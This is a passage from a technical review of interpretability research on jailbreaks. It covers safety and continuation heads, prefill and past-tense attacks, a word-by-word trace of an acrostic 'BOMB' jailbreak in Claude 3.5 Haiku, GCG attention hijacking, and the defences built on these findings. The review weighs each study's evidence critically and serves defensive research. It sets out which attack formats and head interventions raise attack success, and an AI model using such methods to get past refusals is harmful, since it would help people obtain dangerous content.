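They tested the detector on 10 benchmarks using macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts and reaches 1 for perfect classification. Its average score for Llama-3 8B, weighted by benchmark size, was 0.888, compared with 0.797 when the model's own refusals were treated as a detector and 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained to classify harmful prompts. For Gemma 2B on SALAD-Bench, a large set of attacks, the detector scored 0.976 and the model's refusals scored 0.270, which shows that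 a model can contain usable evidence that a prompt is harmful and still answer it.

The detector's weighted score on Llama-2 7B was only 0.752. Much of the shortfall comes from SALAD-Bench, which accounts for about 10,000 of the roughly 25,000 prompts and on which the detector scored 0.649. On two other sets of attacks, the detector did slightly worse than the model's own refusals (0.797 against 0.832, and 0.880 against 0.885). These results cast some doubt on the idea of a robust signal, because Llama-2 7B is one of the two models whose heads the team studied most closely.

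The detector's results are also weak evidence about the strengthened heads in particular, because for Llama-3 8B it averages the top 875 components, while the head analysis identified only 17 strengthened heads and 80 stable ones. The detector needs no gradient training, but the team used labelled prompts to choose the components, how many to average, and the threshold.

False alarms are also a problem. On a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often mistake for harmful ones, the Llama-3 8B detector correctly passed 41.8%, compared with 32.9% for the model itself. Because the detector reads internal activations, only people who run the model themselves can use it.

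## Heads and features that push towards compliance

GCG suffixes got harmful answers from Llama-2 7B while the late refusal head stayed fully active and an affirmation head became much more active. An attack can therefore leave the push towards refusal intact and add a larger push towards compliance. In the earlier invented example, the attack lowered the logit difference between the refusing and the complying word from +3 to −2. It could have done this by lowering the contribution of the refusal components from 4 to −1 while those for compliance stayed at 1, or by raising the contribution of the compliance components from 1 to 6 while those for refusal stayed at 4. The model's answer is the same in both cases, but strengthening the refusal heads would address the cause only in the first.

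A jailbreak prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so training must have built every component that the attack activates. Some of these components might respond only to attacks. Others might also help the model finish sentences or follow instructions, and removing those would damage its ordinary answers too.

### The same suffix in two positions

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* uses an unusually closely matched pair of prompts. Both contain a harmful request and the same suffix, an agreeable phrase that begins a step-by-step guide. Models usually refuse when the suffix is part of the user's message. The jailbreak moves the suffix after the end of the user's turn, so it looks like the start of the model's own answer. This sharply raised the attack success rate in Llama-2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

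The two runs contain the same words, so neither the topic nor the suffix itself can explain the difference. But the last token differs. In the refused run the model is about to begin a reply, while in the jailbroken run it is halfway through a sentence. Any head that helps finish a sentence will therefore behave differently in the two runs, even if the request is harmless.

The researchers ranked heads with path patching, scored by KL divergence and averaged over 100 prompts. In Llama-2 7B, the most influential heads were mainly in layers 15–17 and 25–27. There is a mismatch in how the paper describes this step. According to the text, the team copied a head's output from the jailbroken run into the refused run, but the score is

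$$\Delta = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}}\,\|\,P_{\text{jailbroken}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{refused}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

With the patch as described, a head with no effect would leave $P_{\text{patched}}$ equal to $P_{\text{refused}}$ and get the highest possible score for a harmless-looking patch. The formula makes sense if the team instead copied from the refused run into the jailbroken one.

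This matters less because the ranking only supplied candidates. To find out which way each of the top ten heads pushes, the team set the head's output to zero during attacks. They called it a safety head if the attack success rate rose and a continuation head if the rate fell. They then removed or amplified heads in groups. The table shows the results for groups of three heads in Llama-2 7B, as attack success rates in per cent on three collections of harmful requests.

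| Intervention | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| Safety heads × 5 | 4.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2 | 20.0 | 44.0 |
| Continuation heads × 5 | 64.2 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Random heads removed | 15.6 | 25.0 | 58.0 |

The heads were labelled by the effect of removing them, so the labelling partly determines the directions in the removal rows. The amplification rows are a better test, and their effects are in the same directions. Those rows also have the largest numbers, but no attack multiplies a head's output by five. Removing the continuation heads comes closer to measuring how much the jailbreak depends on them, which is not very much. Attack success fell by between 23% and 30% of its original level, so most of the attacks still worked.

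These results fit the paper's description of the two groups as competitors, though a model can continue a sentence and still refuse. In one example, the unmodified Llama model continued the unfinished guide from mid-sentence and turned it into a warning that the act was unethical. GPT-4 judged each answer from at most 32 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether a model that began to comply would have stopped later.

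The safety heads did different jobs in the two models. The team used a version of Zhao and colleagues' test, in which the model must answer "Yes" if a request is harmful and "No" otherwise. Removing the safety heads from Llama reduced the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen, removing them had no effect on recognition (97.1% both times), but amplifying them fivefold lowered it to 44.6%. The team's explanation is that the Llama heads help to recognise harm, while the Qwen heads push the model to refuse even when it should answer "Yes".

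The team also combined the two groups into a defence. At each word, the model runs three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified and with the continuation heads amplified. The defence then adjusts the logits:

$$z = z_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{continuation}})$$

This lowered attack success in Llama-2 7B from 26% to 11% on JailbreakBench and from 58% to 10% on MaliciousInstruct. With random heads instead of the selected ones, the rates fell only to 24% and 53%, so the choice of heads matters. The researchers chose $\alpha$ using results on these same two test sets, which probably makes the defence look slightly more effective than it is.

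### The same push in models without safety training

If continuation heads belong to ordinary language modelling, a model without safety training should respond to an already started answer in much the same way as a safety-trained model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) makes this comparison for the prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the assistant's turn. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an agreeable opening lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

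Kwon stopped the early tokens of the answer from attending to the forced opening. This raised refusals from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of answers with harmful instructions from 51% to 18%. In a control that removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, the two figures were 1% and 50%.

He then repeated the experiment on the base model, which is the model before any chat or safety training. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% under the control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% under the control. A base model has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, so the opening's effect on the answer must come mostly from the model's general tendency to continue text.

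Safety training still makes a difference after the cut. When the cut lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, the chat model moved a much larger share of the lost probability to refusal words than the base model did (0.24 compared with 0.03 on Kwon's measure). It is unclear whether this is a suppressed refusal mechanism recovering or whether chat models default to refusal words when their computation is disrupted.

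Other results from the same work support the idea that the opening outweighs refusal. With the usual opening, the model answered nearly every harmful request, so the strength of its harm signal did not predict which ones it would refuse. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the harm signal helped predict which (the area under the curve was between 0.63 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The length of the opening also mattered. When Kwon added the harm direction to the model's states during the answer, this restored refusal in 86% of cases after a one-word opening, but in at most 12% after a long one that promised detailed steps.

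The evidence is limited because Kwon worked alone and mostly on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Even after Kwon cut the attention, the models didn't refuse about three quarters of the attacked requests. This is partly because a model computes the first new word at the last token of the forced opening, before the cut can take effect. Later tokens can then pick up the opening's influence from the words that follow it.

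### A jailbreak traced word by word

Sometimes the model writes the compromising opening itself. Lindsey and colleagues traced such an attack in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt never contains the word "bomb". The attacker uses an innocuous phrase whose initials spell the word, and tells the model to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make one. The model writes "BOMB" and a sentence listing some ingredients before it declines to go into detail.

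The attribution graph suggests that in the first step the model spells out the word without recognising the danger. For each word of the phrase, features for that word combine with features for taking initials, and the result raises the probability of outputs containing the right letter. These effects add up only at the output. Nothing inside the model represents a bomb at that point, so the harmful-request features have nothing to respond to. The model's spelling errors fit this account, as it nearly always gets the first three letters right but gets the ending wrong about 10% of the time.

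Once the model has written "BOMB", it can read the word like any other, but it still doesn't refuse. Refusing the plain request depended on features for making a bomb, which need both "make" and "bomb". In the jailbreak, the instruction to make something is in the user's message and "bomb" is in the answer, and the model has not yet combined them. Two candidate features related to harmful requests were active on "BOMB", but at only about 30% and 10% of their highest levels on the plain request.

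The researchers tested this by activating a feature for making a bomb on the word "BOMB", at ten times the level it reached later. The harmful-request features then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features that respond to bombs in general, across a range of strengths, raised the chance of an immediate refusal to 6% at most. So the model had not refused immediately because it had not combined the topic with the request, which attention heads normally do.

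The next few words, "To make a bomb", restate the task, and the graphs attribute them mainly to copying, grammar and the continuation of familiar phrases. Writing them supplies the missing combination of "make" and "bomb", and the features for making a bomb now reach about 80% of their level on the plain request. But the model is already partway through a sentence that introduces instructions, and the chance that it breaks off with "I" and refuses is only about 5%. A word later, about 30% of the possible continuations still avoid naming real ingredients. After the first ingredient, almost every likely next word continues the list until the sentence or clause ends.

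The model returns to refusing after the full stop, when features for the start of a new sentence combine with the harmful-request features and promote "However". This suggests that the model would have refused earlier if the grammar had allowed it. The attack became somewhat more effective when the researchers asked for an answer without punctuation, which is consistent with this explanation.

When the team set the new-sentence features to zero and kept the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change as well, the model went on complying. The features therefore seem to affect refusal mainly by changing where the model attends, which an attribution graph can't show.

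This result comes from one prompt and one model, and replacing a single word of the phrase made the model likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the task. It is still a very clear example of emergent components, because all the features that keep the harmful answer going take initials, copy words or complete sentences, and models routinely use these features for harmless text.

### Answer formats that compete with refusal

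A demand for a particular format can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* studied WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B refuses many of these questions when they are open-ended but gives the letter of the correct option when the prompt asks for a letter. The format instruction is the main trigger. When the prompt uses only the sentence that assigns the model a role, without the format instruction, the refusal score is still about 0.34 to 0.52.

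The heads that contribute most to the answer letter are in layers 24 to 31. When the researchers ablated the top ten, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed little. The effect was weaker in Qwen 3 8B.

These heads pick letters, which is useful in any quiz, so the ability competing with refusal here is clearly an ordinary one. Removing ten of these heads weakened the competition, but the probability of refusal, at 0.05, was still far below normal, perhaps because other heads and the MLPs also promote the letter.

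*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) looked for heads that work against refusal in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. It scored how strongly each head's output, taken alone, pushed a probe towards refusal or compliance. A small fraction of heads pushed strongly against refusal, and the paper calls them "refusal suppression heads". As with continuation heads, the name describes only their effect on refusal, and they may also do other things.

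### A circuit for affirmative answers

Mehrbod and colleagues searched Llama-2 7B for the whole circuit, or set of connections, that produces an affirmative answer to a jailbreak prompt, rather than for particular heads. They optimised suffixes for two sets of harmful requests, one about hacking and stealing and one more general. They used 100 prompts to find the circuit and 50 to test it. For the removal experiments, they used a circuit found by subnetwork probing that contained 5% of the connections.

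The circuit still contains about 80,000 connections, so it could include much besides the jailbreak, such as whatever the model needs to read the request and form a sentence. The researchers trained the circuit to reproduce answers that begin with "Sure", and many harmless answers begin that way too.

Mehrbod and colleagues visualised the circuit and found that its most important nodes attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once. They take this as support for the theory of competing objectives. This support is weak because attention heads often attend to several parts of a prompt, whether or not those parts conflict.

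The paper's abstract reports that removing the circuit for the first token reduces attack success by up to 80%. The 80% is a refusal rate, the highest of four in the paper's table, and comes from removing a circuit trained on the first three tokens of the answer and testing on the general set of requests. Removing the same kind of circuit led to 48% refusals on the hacking set, and removing circuits trained on one token led to 54% and 36%. Refusal rates were 8 to 50 percentage points higher with the circuit removed than with a random first token.

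The removal may also damage other abilities. The ablated model often repeated tokens at the start of its answer and nearly always produced the same output, and the researchers did not test it on harmless tasks. The intact model generates the rest of the answer after the first token, so removing the agreeable opening gives it another chance to refuse, even if the circuit is not specific to attacks. Running the same procedure on harmless requests would help to separate these explanations. If the model stopped answering those too, the circuit would be one that promotes compliance in general.

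### Heads tied to the past tense

Some models answer a harmful request when it asks how people did something in the past. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for the heads that help this attack succeed in four models. They started from 100 harmful requests, made 20 reworded versions of each and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. They then compared requests that got a harmful answer only in the past tense with requests that the model refused in both tenses. Few jailbreak studies include failed attacks as a comparison.

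To find the circuits, they used a refinement of edge attribution patching called integrated gradients. For a connection from $u$ to $v$, the score is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the activations in the two runs. Basic attribution patching takes the gradient at one point. This version averages it over $m$ steps between the two runs, here 100. In the earlier invented example, the basic method gave 1.8 for a true effect of 3. If the gradient averages 2 over the change of 1.5, the new estimate is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$.

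Park and colleagues kept the heads that appeared only in the circuits for successful attacks. This left 11 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 7 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 9 in Gemma 2 9B and 10 in OLMo 2 7B. The comparison is confounded, however, because the circuits for successful attacks included the harmful answer, while those for failed attacks included a refusal. A head that helps to write any compliant answer could therefore appear only in the circuits for successful attacks, whatever the tense of the request.

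Probes partly supported the link with tense. In the Llama model, a classifier reading the best head distinguished past from present with 77% accuracy, and one reading the next best head reached 73%. Guessing would give 50%, and classifiers reading some of the other heads scored below that. Verb forms mark tense fairly clearly, so 77% is fairly low for a supposed tense detector.

### Repairing the tense heads

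Removing the heads lowered attack success by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 points for random heads. For a stronger effect, the team multiplied each channel of a head's output by a number learned to make the model refuse past-tense attacks. They then kept these numbers fixed while fine-tuning the whole model on refusals, and removed them afterwards. This was meant to make the model learn a way of refusing that works around the weakened heads.

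The table shows each model at four stages: original, heads removed, heads scaled, and fine-tuned. Over-refusal is the share of difficult but harmless prompts that the model refused, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 → 29 → 13 → 8 | 28.9 → 34.7 → 66.2 → 66.8 | 68.2 → 65.2 → 64.3 → 68.2 |
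| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51 → 41 → 37 → 8 | 12.9 → 14.6 → 42.6 → 70.5 | 74.2 → 74.0 → 73.1 → 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 → 34 → 26 → 19 | 70.5 → 73.6 → 72.4 → 88.0 | 72.2 → 71.5 → 50.3 → 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 → 22 → 17 → 9 | 43.5 → 45.1 → 48.8 → 69.2 | 60.5 → 60.1 → 59.5 → 60.6 |

The repair mostly stops the attack and preserves general knowledge, which is a real achievement. But Park and colleagues call it surgical, and the over-refusal results don't support that. After the repair, the Llama model refuses two thirds of the difficult harmless prompts, and Qwen's refusal rate on them rises from 12.9% to 70.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture with 30% refusals was worse, with rates of 80.3% and 98.5%. Still, a model that refuses much more of everything will also refuse more past-tense attacks, even if the way it handles tense hasn't been repaired. The training and test prompts also come from the same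 collection of 100 requests.

A control with random heads supports the same conclusion. Scaling ten heads from outside the circuits lowered attack success in Llama from 42% to 25%, so more than half of the 29-point drop from scaling the circuit heads doesn't depend on which heads are chosen. With fine-tuning added, attack success fell to 5% with the random heads, slightly lower than with the circuit heads, but over-refusal rose to 89.0%. Choosing the right heads seems to reduce over-refusal rather than strengthen the defence.

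After the repair, the team rebuilt the circuits for the Llama model, and ten of the eleven heads no longer appeared in them. At least one of those ten carried slightly more information about tense, and probe accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%. Apparently, the model still represents the past tense, but the past tense no longer leads it to answer.

### Is there a separate jailbreak concept?

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about emergent signals, proposing that jailbreak prompts activate a "jailbreak concept" that overrides the model's recognition of toxic content. To extract this concept, they randomly pair jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones, subtract the model's last-token states within each pair, and use singular value decomposition to find the main direction $v$ in these differences. They then translate $v$ into vocabulary words, much as He and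 colleagues did with their probes.

In Mistral 7B, the words for several attacks fit the idea of a push towards compliance, such as "yes" and "sure" for PAIR. For other attacks, the words describe the disguise. AutoDAN, which uses role-play, gave "character" and "persona", requests in Zulu gave "translate", and requests in Base64 gave "decode". GCG suffixes gave fragments such as "plaat" and "bekan", even after the researchers had removed unreadable characters.

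The method would return a direction for any two groups of prompts that differ, so finding one is not evidence that it represents a concept. For some attacks, the "toxic concept" also partly reflects the attack's format. When Zhang and colleagues derived it by comparing jailbreak prompts with harmless ones, AutoDAN prompts again gave "character" and "persona", and Zulu prompts again gave "translate".

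In the researchers' tests, the defence built on these directions detects jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 0.95. It also lowers average attack success from 61% to 2% by adding the toxic direction and subtracting the jailbreak direction. These results are good evidence that the directions are useful, but much weaker evidence that the model has a concept of jailbreaking, because subtracting the difference between jailbroken and refused states moves the model back towards refusal whatever that difference consists of.

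Kwon objects that the account can't explain prefill attacks, since they add nothing to the user's prompt that could carry such a concept. JBShield did not cover prefills, so the objection limits the claim's scope more than it refutes the claim. A better test would put harmless requests into the same templates, translations and encodings. If the "jailbreak concept" is just as active there, it represents the format. The words associated with the concept for Zulu and Base64 attacks suggest that it would be just as active in harmless requests in those formats.

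### How much is specific to attacks

Part of the difficulty comes from using refusals as the baseline. A refusal is short and stereotyped, and most of what a model needs for a helpful answer is inactive while it refuses. Any component that helps with lists, instructions or an agreeable tone will therefore seem to emerge when the model complies. He and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring their affirmation head on harmless prompts. In Llama-2 7B, the head was about as active on those prompts as under several of the attacks.

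Interfering with these components can also reduce performance on harmless tasks. Removing the eleven tense heads lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by three points, so these heads seem to help with ordinary tasks too, though the other three models lost less than one point. The defence that sets continuation heads against safety heads lowered Qwen's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 72.5 to 61.6. Much of that loss comes from the procedure itself, since applying it to random heads also lowered the score, to 65.1. The remaining 3.5-point difference could mean that the selected heads help the model follow instructions, but it is small.

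*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) offers some evidence that not every head that supports compliance is essential to ordinary answers. Fully ablating selected heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved the model's behaviour on benign prompts. But a head can contribute to ordinary answers without being essential to them, because other heads can take over when it is removed. Partially scaling the heads had weak and inconsistent effects, unlike the fairly steady effects in the continuation study.

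On balance, ordinary abilities explain most of the push towards compliance that researchers have traced in detail. The evidence for this is strong for the letter heads, the copying and grammar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and started answers, where base models show the same dependence. The question is still open for the affirmative circuit and the tense heads, because nobody has tested them on enough harmless prompts. No study covered here has shown that a component is active on jailbreak prompts but inactive on harmless requests in the same format.

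Optimised suffixes are the most likely place to find one, because they resemble nothing in normal use. Park and colleagues used the same method as for tense and found four heads in Llama 3.1 8B that appeared only in successful GCG attacks. Only one of the four, in the model's first layer, was also a tense head, and it was the only tense head that remained in the circuits after the repair.

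## Diverted attention and changed paths

Researchers use the word "rerouting" for two different changes. One is diverted attention, where attention heads attend to the attack text instead of the request. The other is a changed path, where the prompt influences the answer through different components. Diverted attention is easier to measure, because the model computes attention weights in every run and researchers can record them. To find a changed path, they have to estimate how strongly each component influences the next.

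### Attention leaving the request

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported an early example of a suffix diverting a model's attention from the request, in Qwen 1.8B. They concluded that the suffix stops the refusal direction from spreading to later token positions, but called this analysis preliminary. They did not establish whether other models and attacks show the same pattern, or whether the shift in attention causes the model to comply.

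Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked for the pattern in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each head, they added up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the request, and divided this sum by its value without attack text:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{p_{\text{attacked}}}{p_{\text{plain}}}, \qquad p = \sum_{i \in \text{request}} A_{n,i}$$

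Here $n$ is the position of the last token. A rate of 1 means the request keeps all its attention, and a rate of 0.3 means it keeps 30%.

Any added text will take some attention, but the team's GCG experiment controls for this by keeping the suffix at 60 tokens throughout the search. In Gemma, the median rate across 100 harmful requests fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 after 2,000 steps, so the same number of tokens took much more attention once optimised. The rate also fell significantly in the other three models.

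A suffix can reduce the attention a request receives without changing the request. An attention head computes a score for each token, exponentiates it and divides by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. As an invented example, suppose the exponentiated scores add up to 8 for the request and 2 for the template, so the request gets 80% of the attention. An unoptimised suffix that adds 2 to the total lowers this to 8/12, or 67%, which is 0.83 times the original share. An optimised suffix that adds 20 lowers it to 8/30, or 27%, which is 0.33 times the original share.

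Failed versions of the same length are harder to find for AutoDAN templates and prompts with many examples of compliance. Hu and colleagues made them by replacing between 12.5% and 100% of the attack text with the letter "x". As they restored more of the original text, attack success rose and the attention rate fell. This comparison is weaker because any coherent passage might attract more attention than a row of x's.

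The attention rates also cover every head in every layer, and most of these heads probably have little to do with refusal. A head whose attention to the request falls from 1% to 0.3% counts as much as one whose attention falls from 90% to 27%. The results are good evidence that these attacks reduce attention to the request in general, but they don't show that the heads needed for refusal attend to it less.

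### Blocking the route from the suffix to the answer

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested whether the information that attention heads carry from a suffix causes the jailbreak. They made 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for one harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests to get nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of at least 0.65 as successes and scores of at most 0.35 as failures.

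Their main causal test was attention knockout. In 1,000 successful attacks, they set the attention scores between two stretches of text to minus infinity in all layers, so that no head could carry information directly from one to the other. Nearly all the attacks failed when they blocked the route from the suffix to the assistant-start tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked routes from the suffix to other tokens, such as the agreeable opening of the answer.

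The suffix does more than make the model begin with "Sure" and continue from there. When the team forced the answer to begin with an agreeable word or with neutral tokens such as spaces and punctuation, blocking the route still stopped nearly every attack. They then supplied a whole agreeable opening before the model wrote anything, and for most suffixes the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks.

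Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, using 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair made the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. The team copied the attention outputs at the assistant-start tokens from the successful run into the failed one, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the answer made only a small further difference.

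Together, these experiments are strong evidence that GCG works through the assistant-start tokens in this model, but they are weaker evidence of how it works there. Blocking attention to the suffix removes the information the heads took from it and also frees attention for the remaining tokens. In the invented example, the request's share would rise from 27% back to 80%. Either change could restore refusal. The copied attention outputs also mix the two effects, because they depend both on what the heads took from the suffix and on what they did or did not take from the request.

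### How much the suffix contributes

Attention weights alone don't show how much a stretch of text contributes, because a head may copy a large vector from one token and a tiny one from another. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured the vectors themselves. Let $y_i$ be the sum of everything that the heads in a layer copy from token $i$ to the last position, and let $y$ be the total over all tokens. The dominance score of a stretch of text $S$ is

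$$D_S = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in S} y_i\right)^{\top} y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that when a GCG suffix was added to a request about bombs, the request's influence began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. They call this dominance hijacking. When they averaged the dominance scores over the upper half of the layers and over 30 requests, GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of added text, which included random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak.

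The comparison with the handwritten jailbreak suggests that extreme dominance is more typical of optimised suffixes than of other jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues describe attention slipping as universal, but they measured a fall in attention to the request, which can happen without any one stretch of attack text dominating. A long role-play prompt, for example, could spread the lost attention over hundreds of tokens.

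A text can contribute a lot and still have a low dominance score. Suppose the suffix contributes the vector (3, 2) and the request contributes (1, −2). The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 4/16 = 0.25. The second coordinates cancel and don't affect either score. If a negative second coordinate promoted refusal, the request would have supplied a normal refusal signal and the suffix would have cancelled it. Dominance scores can't distinguish this case from one in which the heads never attend to the request.

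### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Although the team optimised each suffix for one request, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of all the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%. If suffixes work by hijacking, those that work on more requests should hijack more strongly. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this with 350 suffixes. In layer 20 of Gemma, the rank correlation between a suffix's dominance and its success rate was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). They identified the best layers using a separate set of ten requests and report similar results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

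The correlation remained when the analysis included only attempts that the model refused. Without this check, dominance might have been high merely because the model was about to comply.

Still, a rank correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the ranks. Some of the rest may come from the direction of a suffix's contribution rather than its size. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the size and left the direction, and the role of the MLPs, for later work.

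### Restoring refusal by changing attention

If diverted attention causes jailbreaks, then correcting it should restore refusal. Both teams tried this, in ways that turn out to test different things.

Hu and colleagues first looked at two existing defences. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the answers, and Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that seem most important to the attack. At stronger settings of either defence, the GCG attack succeeded less often and more of the model's attention returned to the request. But both methods damage the attack text itself, so the return of attention could be a side effect of that damage.

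Their own defence, attention sharpening, changes the attention weights directly. It divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature $T$ below 1 before exponentiating them:

$$A'_{i} = \left(\sum_{j} A_{j}\right) \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and the sums run over the prompt. The prompt as a whole keeps the same amount of attention, but more of it goes to the tokens with the highest scores.

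The team tested sharpening on attack prompts that had all succeeded without a defence. With sharpening, the attacks succeeded 51% of the time on average, with rates for individual models ranging from 28% for Gemma to 75% for Mistral. On a test of ordinary answers, the models' average win rate against an older model fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both averages, with 48% and 82.9%.

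Sharpening doesn't necessarily return attention to the request. Suppose the strongest token of the request has an exponentiated score of 2 and the strongest token of the suffix has 4. With $T = 0.5$, these become 4 and 16, so the suffix gains attention relative to the request. Hu and colleagues recognise this and suggest that attention may either return to the request and trigger refusal, or concentrate on the attack text, leaving too little on the request for the model to give a relevant harmful answer. Measuring the attention rate under sharpening would help distinguish these outcomes, but they report only attack success and answer quality.

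Ben-Tov and colleagues reduced the suffix's influence instead. They took the vectors that attention heads copy from the user's tokens to the assistant-start tokens, ranked them by attention weight, and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. The method doesn't require identifying which tokens belong to a suffix, so it can also run on harmless prompts. The table shows percentages without and with the edit. AlpacaEval rates answers to ordinary prompts.

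| Model | GCG attack success | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 56.7 → 55.7 | 65.6 → 63.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 57.5 → 56.9 | 35.2 → 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 |

This edit comes after the model has computed its attention weights, so reducing the suffix's contribution doesn't increase the request's. If all the scaled vectors in the invented example came from the suffix, the suffix's share would fall from 67% to 6.7% while the request's stayed at 27%. The attacks still mostly failed, so the suffix probably contributes something that works against refusal, besides taking attention away from the request. Yin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they found that attack text contributes negatively to the suppressed heads. The evidence from the edit isn't conclusive, because heads in later layers receive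 changed inputs and may attend more to the request.

It is also unclear how far hijacking extends to older models. He and colleagues found that GCG left the late refusal head of Llama-2 7B fully active, which would be surprising if the suffix had almost entirely displaced the request from the final state. Neither attention study included that model.

### Changed paths in graphs of features

Wagle and colleagues make the most explicit claim that jailbreaks change the path of a model's computation. They compare Llama-2 7B's attribution graph for a benign "clean" prompt $x$ with its graph for an attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$. The nodes are features from transcoders with 4,096 features per layer, and an edge's weight is again the source's activation times its effect on the target. They keep the 80 strongest edges per node, and their main analysis uses layers 0 to 5.

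Next they match each node in the clean graph to the node in the attacked graph whose activations are most similar, and discard matches with a cosine similarity below 0.5. If $M(v)$ is the match of node $v$ and $a_v(x)$ is the node's activation on prompt $x$, the suppressed and emergent sets are

$$S_{\text{sup}} = \{v : a_v(x) \gg a_{M(v)}(\tilde{x})\}, \qquad S_{\text{emg}} = \{v : a_v(\tilde{x}) \gg a_{M^{-1}(v)}(x)\}$$

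A node counts as suppressed if its activation in the clean run is above 0.005 and its match in the attacked run has less than half that activation. A node counts as emergent if it is active in the attacked run and has no match in the clean run.

For rerouting, they multiply the weights along a path $p$ to get its strength $A(p)$. They then compute the relative change for the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph and take the average:

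$$R(p) = \frac{\lvert A(p;\tilde{x}) - A(p;x)\rvert}{A(p;x) + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. The table gives the correlation of each measure with success.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall graph difference | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Suppressed nodes | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |
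| Emergent nodes | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route around safety mechanisms without switching them off. They write that only the interval for rerouting excludes zero, but two of the other intervals also exclude it. Intervals of this kind are not very reliable with only four successful jailbreaks.

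### What the clean prompts allow the study to find

The finding about suppression can't support that conclusion, because the clean prompts are harmless questions. A feature that responds to danger is usually inactive on a question about gravity, so an attack has nothing to suppress. The researchers would have needed to run the model on the plain harmful requests to find out whether jailbreaks suppress safety features.

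The pairs vary in quality. In the ten "context-switching" pairs, the clean question shares a topic with the start of the attack, which then moves to something harmful, for example from cooking to chemistry to explosives. Three of these ten attacks succeeded, and the fourth successful attack has a similar structure. The attacks that used personas, hypothetical framing, special modes or orders to ignore instructions all failed.

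The correlation rises to 0.865 within the ten context-switching pairs, so it isn't simply a difference between these types of attack. When Wagle and colleagues add the fourth success to this group, all four successes have rerouting values of at least 0.88, and the seven failures have values of at most 0.67. If the values were unrelated to success, the successes would have the four highest values in only one of 330 possible arrangements. But the team chose this group and the threshold of 0.8 after seeing the results. The values could also reflect how much the attack's wording differs from the clean question, which the team didn't control for.

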